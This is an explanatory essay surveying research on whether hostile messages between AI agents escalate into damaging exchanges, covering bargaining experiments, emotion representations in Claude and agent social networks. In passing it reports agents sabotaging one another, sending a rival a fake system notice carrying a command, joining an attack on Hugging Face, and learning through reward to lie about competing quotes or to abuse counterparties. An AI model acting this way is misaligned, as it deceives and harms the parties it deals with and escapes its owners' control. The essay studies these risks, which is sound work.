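# Can one AI agent's hostility provoke another into a damaging exchange?

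## What it means for an exchange between AI agents to go badly

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools or sending messages, with little human direction. Increasingly, those messages go to other agents. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes agents that direct subordinate agents, run experiments on other models and review one another's work. Agents also do business with each other. They already negotiate supplier contracts, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is consulting law firms about how an agent can bargain for a client without crushing the other side. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that transact "at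 scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". When people bargain or work together, they can lose more from a quarrel than the thing they disagreed about was worth. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether the same can happen between two agents when no person reads the messages as they are sent.

In an invented example, a café owner tells a buying agent to find a used coffee grinder for no more than $450. A shop has told its selling agent to accept no less than $380. Neither agent knows the other's limit, but any price from $380 to $450 would suit both owners. The selling agent asks for $480 and the buying agent offers $350. The selling agent replies that only an idiot would open at that figure. The buying agent answers that it does not deal with con artists, and ends the negotiation. Without a sale, the two owners together lose $70 of possible gain.

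The selling agent's reply was a hostile message, meaning text that insults, threatens, belittles or accuses its recipient, whether or not its factual claims are true. The buying agent's answer turned the exchange into an escalation, a series of turns in which each side's words or actions become more hostile or more damaging. *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025), a study of debating agents, separates hostility into mild (sarcasm, smugness), moderate (condescension, calling an argument idiotic) and heavy (insults, open contempt). Firmness alone is not hostility. Under the labelling rules of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a negotiation study, a refusal counts as threatening language only if the agent threatens a consequence along with it. If the selling agent had written only that $350 was too low, its message would not have been hostile.

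### How two agents converse

During a conversation, a language model's trained parameters normally stay fixed. What changes is the context: all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including its owner's instructions and the messages so far. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, write a single turn as

x ~ π(· | C, r)

Here x is the new message, C is the context and r is the agent's role. The model π assigns a probability to every possible message, given C and r. The software draws one message and adds it to what the other agents can read, and then the next agent takes its turn. Wang and colleagues call this an observe–generate–update loop. In the grinder sale, the word "idiot" entered the buying agent's context, and the accusation about con artists would have entered the selling agent's context if the negotiation had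 continued.

An insult can therefore affect a later reply only through text, but that text may last a long time. Some agents reread the transcript, the full record of earlier messages, while others read a memory summary, a shorter account that replaces it. Wang and colleagues tested both arrangements.

An agent may not see everything its counterpart writes. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a price negotiation in which every turn has private reasoning, a line of dialogue and a formal move, such as an offer, a deal or a decision to quit. The software removes the private reasoning before the other agent reads the history, so an agent that is insulted sees the dialogue and the move but not the reasoning behind them.

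An agent's messages can also differ from its actions. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents played a game in which each could cooperate or defect, and some recommended defecting in the language of mutual benefit and repaired trust. The researchers could not tell whether this was deliberate persuasion, a misreading of the payoffs or inconsistency. Whatever the cause, a friendly message is weak evidence of a friendly action, and there is no obvious reason to think a hostile message is better evidence of a hostile one.

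### Four bad outcomes

The mildest bad outcome is hostile wording. Researchers usually measure it with a toxicity score, a classifier's rating from 0 to 1 of how rude or abusive a text is. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) uses a classifier that detects comments "likely to make someone leave a discussion" and counts scores above 0.6 as toxic. Wang and colleagues use a different classifier and a threshold of 0.5. These thresholds are conventions, and the score measures wording, not harm. Two agents could trade insults and still settle on a fair price. Much of the harm messages can cause also has little to do with tone. In tests by Microsoft, a single malicious message passed from agent to agent and extracted private data at each step.

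Hostility can also make work slower or worse. *The High Cost of Incivility* set two agents to debate and, in half of its design, told one of them, chosen at random, to be toxic. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) extended the experiment to two more models. Debates with a toxic agent took significantly more rounds to reach agreement, but the toxic agent won more often than its civil counterpart, so agents' owners may not see rudeness as bad for business. The extra rounds may reveal little about how the other agent reacted, because an agent told to show contempt may simply concede late.

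In bargaining, worse work means a worse price. Liu and colleagues scored a buying agent on each completed purchase as

R = (B − P) / (B − C)

where B is the buyer's budget, P the final price and C (here) the seller's cost. The score is the share of the available gain that the buyer keeps, and a negotiation without a deal scores zero. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, averaged 0.402 against a seller with no particular manner. Against a seller told to be aggressive and mean, with threats and harsh language, it averaged 0.126. Counting only completed deals, its share fell from 0.438 to 0.139. On the coffee grinder, that would be the difference between paying about $419 and paying about $440. Taken together, the two sets of figures imply that roughly nine negotiations in ten still ended in a deal. For the most part, then, the buyer did not storm out; it overpaid.

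Sometimes the agents do fail to reach a deal. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave buying and selling agents emotions through their instructions and had them negotiate over 350 real products. Angry buyers closed only 0.39% of deals, but this is little evidence of provocation because the angry agent also decided whether to accept. A better test is how neutral buyers responded to different sellers. When the instructions only named the emotion, neutral buyers closed 18.70% of deals with neutral sellers and 8.55% with angry ones.

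That is a large drop, but several features of the experiment limit what it can prove. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed. The models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, were already old when the study appeared. Angry sellers may also have bargained harder, so some deals may have been lost over price rather than tone. In the main version of the experiment, which told them to resist aggressive discount requests, the average discount in completed deals was 7.8% with angry sellers and 16.0% with neutral ones.

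The most serious outcome is harmful action, in which an agent goes beyond words and refusals and does damage, such as deleting another agent's files or locking it out of a machine.

### Three triggers

Any of these outcomes can have a cause other than rudeness, and studies of "conflict" between agents often mix several causes. In the grinder sale, the trigger was hostile wording. The owners' limits overlapped, so the agents would probably have agreed on a price without the insult.

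Suppose instead that the café owner could pay only $300. Then no price would suit both sides, and even two courteous agents should fail to agree. The trigger here is conflicting goals, which can be more powerful than hostility. Liu and colleagues also tested a seller instructed to be stubborn, praise its own position and refuse nearly all offers. GPT-5.4 scored an average of −0.001 against this seller, compared with 0.126 against the abusive one. Conflicting goals can also lead to deceit. Cassel and colleagues had agents compete for time on a shared server. One agent, unable to run its jobs, sent its rival a fake system notice that contained no insult but included a command meant to free up space in the queue.

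The remaining trigger is interference that an agent interprets as hostile. Suppose the buying agent checks the shop's listing so often that the website slows down, and the selling agent concludes that a competitor is sabotaging it. Neither agent has been rude, and the café and the shop may both want the sale. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three coding agents with incompatible instructions that took one another's work for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. That case combined conflicting goals with interference and did not start with an insult.

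One trigger can also lead to another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), some agents sent intimidating messages to competitors to gain an advantage. Competition produced the hostile wording, but the agent that received it would still have to respond to it. An experimenter can isolate the effect of wording by instructing one agent to be rude and changing nothing else. In quarrels that arise on their own, that effect is seldom so easy to separate from the effects of other triggers.

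### From one message to real damage

A single hostile message can set off a damaging escalation only if three conditions hold in turn. The message must make the other agent's reply more hostile. That reply must then make the first agent more hostile too. Finally, the exchange must affect something that matters, such as money, a contract or a computer system.

Testing whether hostility changes another agent's replies requires comparing the exchange with the same one without the hostility. Wang and colleagues ran pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they instructed one agent to be hostile or constructive, then scored the other agents' messages.

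Hostility can change an agent's reply without making it hostile. GPT-5.4 mostly made concessions to the abusive seller. In another of Cassel and colleagues' settings, a managing agent saw an automated reviewer abuse a subordinate agent over its code. Claude, Gemini and GPT models in the managing role comforted the subordinate in 43% of trials, while no model filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10% of its trials. These figures describe a bystander's response, though, and the abused agent might behave differently.

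Whether hostility then builds up depends on how much hostility a reply returns for each unit received, which can be called the gain. A quarrel dies down if the gain is below 1 and escalates if it is above 1. Even an escalating quarrel may stay harmless if the agents can only write, but it matters more if they can sign contracts or administer servers.

Because every condition must hold, the whole sequence can be much less likely than any one step. As an illustration, if each condition held half the time, given the ones before it, one hostile message in sixteen would end in damage. But agents may exchange enormous numbers of messages, so an event that is rare per conversation could still be common overall. Less serious failures also don't need the full sequence. The grinder sale collapsed after one hostile reply, and a buyer that gives in to abuse overpays without sending any hostile reply.

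### Where the worry sits in research on multi-agent risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the most comprehensive overview of the field, distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although they should not. Hostile messages can occur in more than one of these categories. The grinder sale is a case of conflict, but a quarrel between a coding agent and a reviewing agent on the same project would be miscoordination.

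Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, two of which bear directly on escalation. One is destabilising dynamics. In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen its behaviour. Their best-known example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms are widely thought to have made the crash worse, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. The algorithms acted faster than their human overseers could. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Loops like this can run away without any anger, because each side only has to react to the other.

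It is unclear how far this carries over to conversation. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on such dynamics has used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. Many of the results concern agents that change their strategies through learning, whereas two agents in a conversation usually keep the same parameters, and only what they have read changes from turn to turn.

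The other relevant factor is selection pressures, the forces that favour some behaviours over others as AI systems develop. Training that rewards an agent for outperforming its rivals might favour aggression or spite. Human data might do so too, both in pre-training, when a model first learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human text, and in fine-tuning, when later training on examples or rewards shapes how it behaves. Hammond and colleagues point to human tendencies that may worsen conflict, such as vengefulness and the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

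Their sections on selection pressures and destabilising dynamics cover conflict and instability in general, and do not discuss rude messages. They make it plausible that agents could retaliate and that retaliation could escalate, but they offer no evidence that an insult is enough to start the process. More recent work has focused on other problems. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) deals mainly with agents that cooperated when they should have worked independently, but cautions against treating collusion as the only danger and suggests that competitive training might lead to conflict.

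Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to make AI agents less vengeful by modifying the human-generated data or the training processes behind them, though they don't present this as a tested method. They add that a willingness to punish those who break agreements is critical to cooperation in many settings, and that carefully calibrated punishment would support it better than vengefulness. An agent that never pushes back might fare like GPT-5.4 in the price negotiations, which usually kept dealing with the abusive seller and paid more.

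## How a hostile message changes the next reply

A language model writes each message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the context affects every choice. In pre-training, the model learned from text in which people often answer an insult with an insult. Once the selling agent's remark about an idiot is in the buying agent's context, a retort becomes a more plausible continuation.

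In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, the linguists Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) describe a "pressure to match the perceived or anticipated (im)politeness of other participants" in human conversation. They compare it to balancing accounts, with an insult as a debt that a counter-insult settles. To predict human conversation well, a model has to learn this pattern and its exceptions, since people sometimes apologise or walk away.

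Fine-tuning works against this habit because developers train chat models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to mark down abusive replies. This makes a polite answer more likely, even in a hostile conversation. As an invented example, suppose that pre-training alone would give a 40% chance of a retort after one insult and a 90% chance after ten in a row. If fine-tuning divides the odds of a retort by 50, those chances fall to about 1.3% and 15%. Real fine-tuning may not reduce the odds by a fixed factor, but the example illustrates how a model could stay polite after one insult and become noticeably ruder after many, without any change in its parameters.

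### How Claude represents an angry speaker

Keeping track of who is angry makes it easier to predict what follows an insult. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. To predict such messages, a model needs some internal way to tell the two apart.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind that article, looked for it inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each emotion they calculated

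v(e) = a(e) − a(all)

where a(e) is the average activation across stories about emotion e, and a(all) is the average across all the emotions. After some cleaning to remove patterns unrelated to emotion, the result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's internal space that stands for the concept. Researchers can measure how strongly the model is representing anger at a given word. They can also add the vector to the activations, a technique called steering, to test whether the representation changes what the model writes.

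Hostility in a prompt can carry into the reply. In one test, researchers added a "hostile" steering vector to a model's activations over the part of the prompt that described a task. Weak steering barely changed the reply, but strong steering produced abuse, including the line "You're a pathetic excuse for a human being". Politeness training had evidently not removed the model's ability to write like this. Steering at that strength also damages the model's grasp of the prompt, so the result is a poor guide to how it would respond to an ordinary insult.

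A message from an angry speaker seems to have a different effect, with a default response closer to appeasement than to anger in return. The model has separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" lies closest to the current speaker's "sorry" and "guilty" vectors, followed by "docile". The similarities are moderate, at 0.36 or less on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers steered with this vector after a plain greeting, Claude apologised to a user who had not complained. GPT-5.4's concessions to an abusive seller fit the same pattern, although it is a different company's model.

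Other pairings look less calming. The vector for a nervous counterpart lies closest to "impatient" and "grumpy", and Sofroniew and colleagues point out that responding this way could make the counterpart more nervous. Across emotions, though, high-intensity emotions in one speaker tended to go with low-intensity ones in the other (a correlation of −0.47). If replies follow that pattern, they should calm a heated exchange. But Claude wrote the dialogues from which the researchers derived these vectors, so the pattern may partly reflect how Claude thinks a conversation should go.

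The researchers also sent the model direct attacks, such as telling it that it was completely useless or that its work was garbage. It typically answered calmly. Its ordinary anger vector showed little activity, but an "anger deflection" vector, derived from dialogues in which a character has reason to be angry and hides it, became active. Steering with deflection vectors had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail in a separate test, so Sofroniew and colleagues think the vector represents the act of not showing anger rather than hidden anger.

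After the model's later training, "spiteful" and "obstinate" were less active just before a reply, but so were "playful" and "enthusiastic", while "brooding" and "reflective" were more active. The changes were much the same for neutral prompts as for emotionally difficult ones (a correlation of 0.90). The training seems to have changed the model's general manner, with little sign of a special response to provocation.

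Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations alter its output but do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in biological systems. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that a model can represent an emotion and attribute it to a user or a fictional character, so an active anger vector does not show that the model is about to write something angry. The evidence also comes from only one model and one method.

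Most of these tests used conversations between a person and an assistant. When Sofroniew and colleagues relabelled the speakers as two generic people, they found nearly the same vectors, so the same mechanism probably operates when the other speaker is an agent. Confirming this would take an experiment with two agents.

### ChatGPT in a parking dispute

Tantucci and Culpeper, linguists at Lancaster University, tested whether a model's replies grow ruder as a quarrel goes on. They used five real arguments over parking spaces that bystanders or participants had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the human conversation so far, asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another, and then asked it to explain its choice.

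They scored each turn, human or machine, as

score = 2 × (impolite constructions) + (impolite words) + (1 if the turn targets "you") + (scaled word count)

The exclamation "Idiot!" gets 2 points for the construction and 1 for the word, a total of 3 before the adjustment for length. Adding a swear word and "you" raises the total to 5. The formula measures the effort a speaker puts into being rude, so it leaves out sarcasm and other implied insults, which the researchers coded separately.

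ChatGPT was less rude than the people overall. Its turns averaged about 1.0 points, and the human turns averaged about half a point more. Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference is between 0.08 and 0.97 points (the 95% credible interval). Much of the gap came from swearing, which ChatGPT mostly avoided. It relied more on implication, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human ones. When one man in the films threatened another, the real reply was an obscenity, while ChatGPT's was "real tough guy, aren't you?" In both sets of conversations, turns with implied insults tended to get milder replies.

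ChatGPT's replies got ruder over time, with their rudeness score rising by 0.08 points per turn. Late in the disputes, they included "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to scratch someone's car with a key. ChatGPT could also be ruder than the person whose part it was playing. When one woman joined a quarrel, she politely asked a man to move, but the opening line ChatGPT wrote for her was "Jesus, get a grip".

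Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the memory of a hostile conversation can override a model's moral safeguards. The headline of AlphaGalileo's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, is bolder than the averages support. There are several reasons to read the result more narrowly.

The most important caveat is that ChatGPT was asked to predict what an angry stranger in a car park would say next, not to defend itself. A good prediction would be rude, so the rude replies don't show that ChatGPT itself was provoked. The finding matters for agents that are assigned a persona, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent acting as itself would respond to abuse.

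A simpler explanation for the rise over time is also possible. Human disputes of this kind tend to escalate, and ChatGPT read the human turns at every step, so its later replies may have been ruder because the latest human turn was ruder, with no build-up from earlier ones. Separating these explanations would require, for example, putting the same insult early in some conversations and late in others. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the interval for the slope runs from 0.01 to 0.14 points per turn, which over 15 turns could mean a rise of 0.15 points or of 2.1. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* does not give the total number of turns, but five short arguments cannot contain very many.

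The experiment also does not measure the gain of ChatGPT's replies. Tantucci and Culpeper treat it as evidence of matching that ChatGPT's turns scored, on average, about as high as the turns they followed, but the two averages can be equal even if the rudest turns receive the mildest replies. The next human turn came from the film regardless of what ChatGPT wrote, so its replies could not provoke anyone.

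A model can respond differently when it is addressed directly. Quan and Chen (2025), whose work Tantucci and Culpeper review, sent ChatGPT 4.0 artificially impolite prompts. It became less engaged than it was with polite prompts, but not clearly impolite.

### Rude requests and the quality of the work

An agent that stays civil might still do worse work for a rude counterpart. Researchers have mostly studied this by adding polite or insulting wording to exam questions and checking whether the model's accuracy changes. The insults are meant to represent a human user's, but the model receives them as text in its context, just as it would receive insults from another agent.

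Studies conflict on whether rude prompts make models less accurate. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, each in five tones. ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models and mostly found the opposite, with accuracy higher for neutral or very polite prompts than for very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and lower in only 5. Few of the differences were large. In one of the clearer cases, accuracy with neutral prompts was about 3 percentage points higher than with very rude ones, but also about 2 points higher than with very polite ones.

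The two studies used different models and questions, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. The effects are also small. A gap of 4 points on 50 questions is only two questions, and a different set of 50 might have reversed it. The tally of 27 against 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some comparisons reuse the same answers to very rude prompts. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* found statistically significant effects only in some tasks, mainly in the humanities. The studies provide no good evidence that an insult reliably makes a model better or worse at answering questions.

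Nobody has a well-tested account of how tone would affect accuracy. Zarra and Chiheb propose that polite words shift how much attention a model gives to different parts of a prompt, and they reported a 14.1% gain in "linguistic sophistication" from polite prompts. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of politeness across languages and models, points out that they tested only one model, which dates from 2019, has 82 million parameters and was not trained to follow instructions. Modern assistants are far larger and have had a great deal of such training.

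Accuracy is also different from willingness to help. A model that can answer correctly might still give a less helpful answer or refuse. Length is a rough clue to willingness, but the findings here are mixed too. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that prompts without politeness drew over 14 more tokens on average, which doesn't suggest that the model was holding back. A study by Sato, reviewed in *No Universal Courtesy*, found that polite prompts drew more detailed answers and direct prompts drew more task-focused ones. However, a direct prompt isn't the same as a rude one, and longer answers aren't necessarily more helpful.

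Sofroniew and colleagues collected evidence that bears more directly on willingness. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being thanked for its help scored 2334, formatting data into tables 1374, and having its competence doubted 1162. Under the usual Elo formula, the model would choose formatting tables over having its competence doubted about 77% of the time.

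These are stated preferences between short descriptions, and they may not carry over to how the model behaves when doing a task. A selling agent cannot usually choose its customers, and being doubted is milder than being abused. Still, the ratings suggest that a rude agent could lose business without ever receiving a rude reply if other agents can choose whom to work with. For instance, a managing agent might pick a different subordinate, or a buying agent a different supplier.

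### Toxic replies on Chirper.ai

Researchers have studied what agents write to each other on social networks built for them. On one such network, Chirper.ai, launched in 2023, people write a persona for an agent, which then posts and comments by itself. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, obtained 10.42 million texts from about 75,000 of these agents and analysed the roughly 8 million in English. They scored each text for toxicity and counted the top 10% as toxic. They reached the same conclusions with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

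Researchers treated each comment as a reply to the post above it and found that toxic replies were more likely after toxic posts. Agents that had answered more posts were also more likely to have written at least one toxic reply, especially when those posts were toxic. A simple classifier given only the number of toxic posts an agent had answered could predict with about 87% accuracy whether that agent ever wrote a toxic reply. Guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 61% of agents.

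Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that exposure plays a central role in shaping toxic behaviour. The data fit that conclusion, but they also fit several other explanations.

Take the rise with exposure. An agent that writes more comments has more chances to write a toxic one, even if nothing it reads affects it. If each comment has a fixed probability p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic comment in n is

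1 − (1 − p)^n

If each comment has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance that an agent has written at least one toxic comment is 18% after 10 comments, 64% after 50 and 95% after 150, even though the agent has not changed. On Chirper.ai the chance rose after civil posts as well as toxic ones, as we would expect if the rise came from the number of comments. The classifier has the same weakness, since agents that have answered many toxic posts have usually written many comments.

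Toxic posts were followed by more toxicity than the same number of civil posts, so the number of posts alone cannot explain the difference. This is the study's best evidence that agents react to toxic posts. But the agents chose which posts to answer, and Coppolillo and colleagues could observe exposure only where an agent had commented. An agent with a crude persona might seek out crude posts and would have been crude anywhere. Topic could also explain the difference, because a post about sex or violence tends to draw replies that a classifier marks as toxic even when neither agent is hostile.

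The researchers used a Gemini model to check the persona descriptions, and it classified about 68% of the agents with toxic replies as having no explicit instruction to be toxic. This weakens the persona explanation but doesn't rule it out. The check looked for things like hate speech, sexual content and conspiracy theories, so a persona described as a sarcastic bully with a short temper could have passed as harmless.

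They also found that agents that more often answered toxic posts in kind tended to have a smaller share of unprovoked replies among their toxic ones (a correlation of −0.81). Part of this pattern is arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that there are two types of agent, one reactive and one spontaneous. When an agent answers more toxic posts in kind, its reaction rate rises, and its unprovoked replies become a smaller share of its toxic replies. Suppose an agent answers 20 toxic posts, 5 of them with toxic replies, and also gives 5 toxic replies to civil posts. Its reaction rate is 25%, and half of its toxic replies are unprovoked. If it instead gives 15 toxic replies to the toxic posts and changes nothing else, its reaction rate rises to 75% and its unprovoked share falls to 25%.

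Current models with more training against abuse may behave differently from the agents on Chirper.ai. Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% of the content there, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which dates from 2022, wrote another 35%, and GPT-4 wrote 0.3%. Some of the others, such as Dolphin and Spicyboros, are open models known for light filtering.

Even these agents often stayed civil. Coppolillo and colleagues found that the number of toxic posts an agent had answered correlated more strongly with its civil replies (0.96) than with its toxic ones (0.75). Very active agents have high counts of both, so these correlations don't show how often a toxic post got a toxic reply. The chance that an agent had written any toxic reply is better evidence, and it levelled off only after about 50 toxic posts. If toxic posts usually got toxic replies, most agents would have written one after the first few.

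### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, resembles Reddit, with posts, threaded comments and votes. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,000 agents there during its first month. They examined about 1 million posts and 3.2 million comments, and used a GPT model to label conflict.

They report that early conflict in a thread significantly raised the likelihood of later conflict, yet agents showed much less interpersonal conflict than people do online and tended to disengage from hostile content. Both findings can be true if most agents ignore a hostile comment and a few join in. Those few need not be the agents that received the abuse, so a thread can become hostile without anyone retaliating. Some threads may also have had conflict both early and late because their subject was divisive from the start.

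The disengagement is also hard to interpret because agents on Moltbook rarely converse. Feng and colleagues found that 65.6% of posts received no comments and that only 2.9% of pairs of agents commented on each other's posts. Replies to replies made up 0.5% of the activity they measured. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 27,269 agents over nine days, with reciprocity at 4.1% and 88.8% of comments shallow. If agents usually leave any message unanswered, their silence after an insult may not be restraint. A more useful test would compare reply rates for hostile and civil comments on the same subject.

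The hostilities may not have started with agents either, since people set up Moltbook's agents and can tell them what to write. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of malicious behaviour on the platform, reports that Li (2026) attributes the anti-human hostility there to human direction. The replies would still be evidence of how agents respond to hostility, because an agent reads an insult the same way whoever is behind it, but people may have directed some of the replies too.

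Votes could in principle discourage abuse, as they do on some human platforms. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents almost never downvoted anything, and found no evidence that they enforced community norms. Feng and colleagues did find agents objecting in words. In February 2026, automated posts for a token-trading scheme flooded the site, with more than 356,000 in a single day. Of 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities with no connection to the scheme, 305 were complaints, including one about "mint spam" that had left "zero actual conversations". The other two-thirds or so mentioned the flood without complaint. The spam contained no insults, and the agents who complained were objecting to interference.

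## What training data teaches a model to do when provoked

Agents on Chirper.ai and Moltbook follow instructions that people wrote for them, so it is hard to tell whether their hostile replies come from those instructions or from the model itself. A model could learn to answer abuse with abuse from human quarrels in its pre-training text, or from fine-tuning that rewards it for being tough with opponents. Someone might also deliberately cause this behaviour through data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data to make a model behave in an unwanted way.

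In each case the result would probably be conditional behaviour, which appears only when a certain kind of input is present. A developer's first tests might miss a model that insults only those who insult it, though they would catch one that insulted everyone.

### Why polite tests miss it

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 replies. Only 1,000 of them answer hostile messages, and 800 of those 1,000 are hostile. The agent answers every civil message civilly. Its overall rate of hostile replies is

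(1,000 / 100,000) × (800 / 1,000) = 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%

When provoked, the agent gives a hostile reply 80% of the time. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would find the agent civil more than 99% of the time. Testing it with polite prompts would produce no hostile replies, however many prompts the developer used.

Checking a random sample of real replies is better, but slow. A sample of 100 has about a 45% chance of containing no hostile replies. Sending the model ten deliberate insults would reveal far more. If each has a 20% chance of getting a civil answer, the chance that all ten do is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

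The overall rate of hostile replies also depends on how many of the messages an agent receives are hostile. If the agent moved to a market where 20% of messages were hostile, 16% of its replies would be hostile, even with the same parameters. A low rate among polite human users is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave among other agents.

Developers' own audits go well beyond polite prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model, reports about 2,600 investigations in which other AI models tried to draw out many kinds of misbehaviour. But the published scores are averages over all of these investigations, so they can hide a tendency that appears in only a few scenarios.

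### Human quarrels in pre-training text

For each prediction in pre-training, a model incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what the person actually wrote. To simplify, suppose that every reply to an insult is either a retort or a calm answer, and that a share q of the replies in the training text are retorts. If the model gives a retort probability p, its average penalty is

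−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q, so a model that fits its training text well reproduces the rate at which people retaliate in that text. It can also learn a separate rate for each situation it can distinguish, such as insults between strangers, between friends, or from a customer.

However, q is a share of written replies, so it leaves out people who ignore an insult. Imagine that 100 people are insulted online. Seventy say nothing, 20 retort and 10 answer calmly. Only 20% of the people retaliated, but the model learns from the replies, and two-thirds of those are retaliation. These numbers are invented, and the real bias is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record. The bias could matter more for agents than for people if the software requires an agent to write at every turn.

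Human text also teaches a model that the right reply depends on who is speaking. Employees seldom answer a rude manager as they would a rude stranger. *Call Me a Jerk*, a 2025 study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, found a similar sensitivity to status in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In one test, the researchers asked the model to insult the user. It complied about a third of the time when the request cited an assurance from a man who knew nothing about AI, and more than 70% of the time when the request cited a famous AI researcher instead.

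If agents treat one another in the same way, an agent might apologize when a managing agent insults it but retort when a subordinate makes the same insult. The experiment did not test this, since the request came from a person and the status belonged to somebody outside the conversation.

Fine-tuning can teach deference too. Anderson reports that OpenAI trains some models to work as subagents, which take instructions from a managing agent. OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another during their attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A deferential agent is less likely to start a quarrel, but it may also go along with things it should refuse. The UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs reviewed tests of Opus 4.8 and found only one clear case of seriously concerning high-stakes behaviour. According to Anthropic,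 the model in that case was following instructions from another AI system.

Agents' own conflicts may eventually become training data too. Anderson expects accounts of the Hugging Face attack to enter future training data, where they could slightly reinforce the behaviour they describe. He is more concerned about repeated incidents. The same reasoning would apply to quarrels between agents on a public site such as Moltbook.

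A developer can later change whatever a model learns in pre-training. Preference training usually makes toxic replies less likely, but other kinds of fine-tuning can make them more likely.

### How a reward for winning can teach aggression

Developers have good reason to want agents that are harder to exploit. Futurism describes an agent that ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

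One way to make an agent tougher is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the messages from its better attempts more likely. In a simple version, each update follows the rule

change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(x | C, r)

Here R is the reward for an attempt and b is the average reward for similar attempts. As before, π(x | C, r) is the probability of message x given the context C and the agent's role r. ∇ gives the direction to move the parameters to make that message more likely. When R is higher than b, the update makes all the attempt's messages more likely, including any that contributed nothing to the result.

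Suppose a buying agent makes 100 practice purchases from a stubborn supplier. In half of them it happens to invent a lower quote from a competing supplier, and it saves $60 on average. In the other half it tells the truth and saves $40. The overall average is $50, so training tends to make the dishonest messages more likely and the honest ones less likely. This can happen without anyone asking the agent to lie, because the reward counts only money. If lying saves more money only against stubborn suppliers, the model may learn to lie only to them.

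Abuse could spread in the same way wherever it gets results. GPT-5.4 made large concessions to an abusive seller in the price negotiations run by Liu and colleagues. A selling agent trained against buyers like that, and rewarded only for profit, might well learn to be abusive because the buyers' concessions would reward abuse.

Anderson says competitive training might also encourage agents to try to gain power over others. If developers instead reward each agent in a team for its share of the work, agents might claim credit dishonestly or hide what they contributed. He also warns against relying on a second model to catch and penalise bad behaviour, because as long as the behaviour earns a high reward, the agent has an incentive to learn a subtler version of it.

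### The training Anthropic removed from Claude

Anthropic's experience with two versions of Claude is the best-documented case of training for toughness going wrong. Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and each model's main score is an average over five runs.

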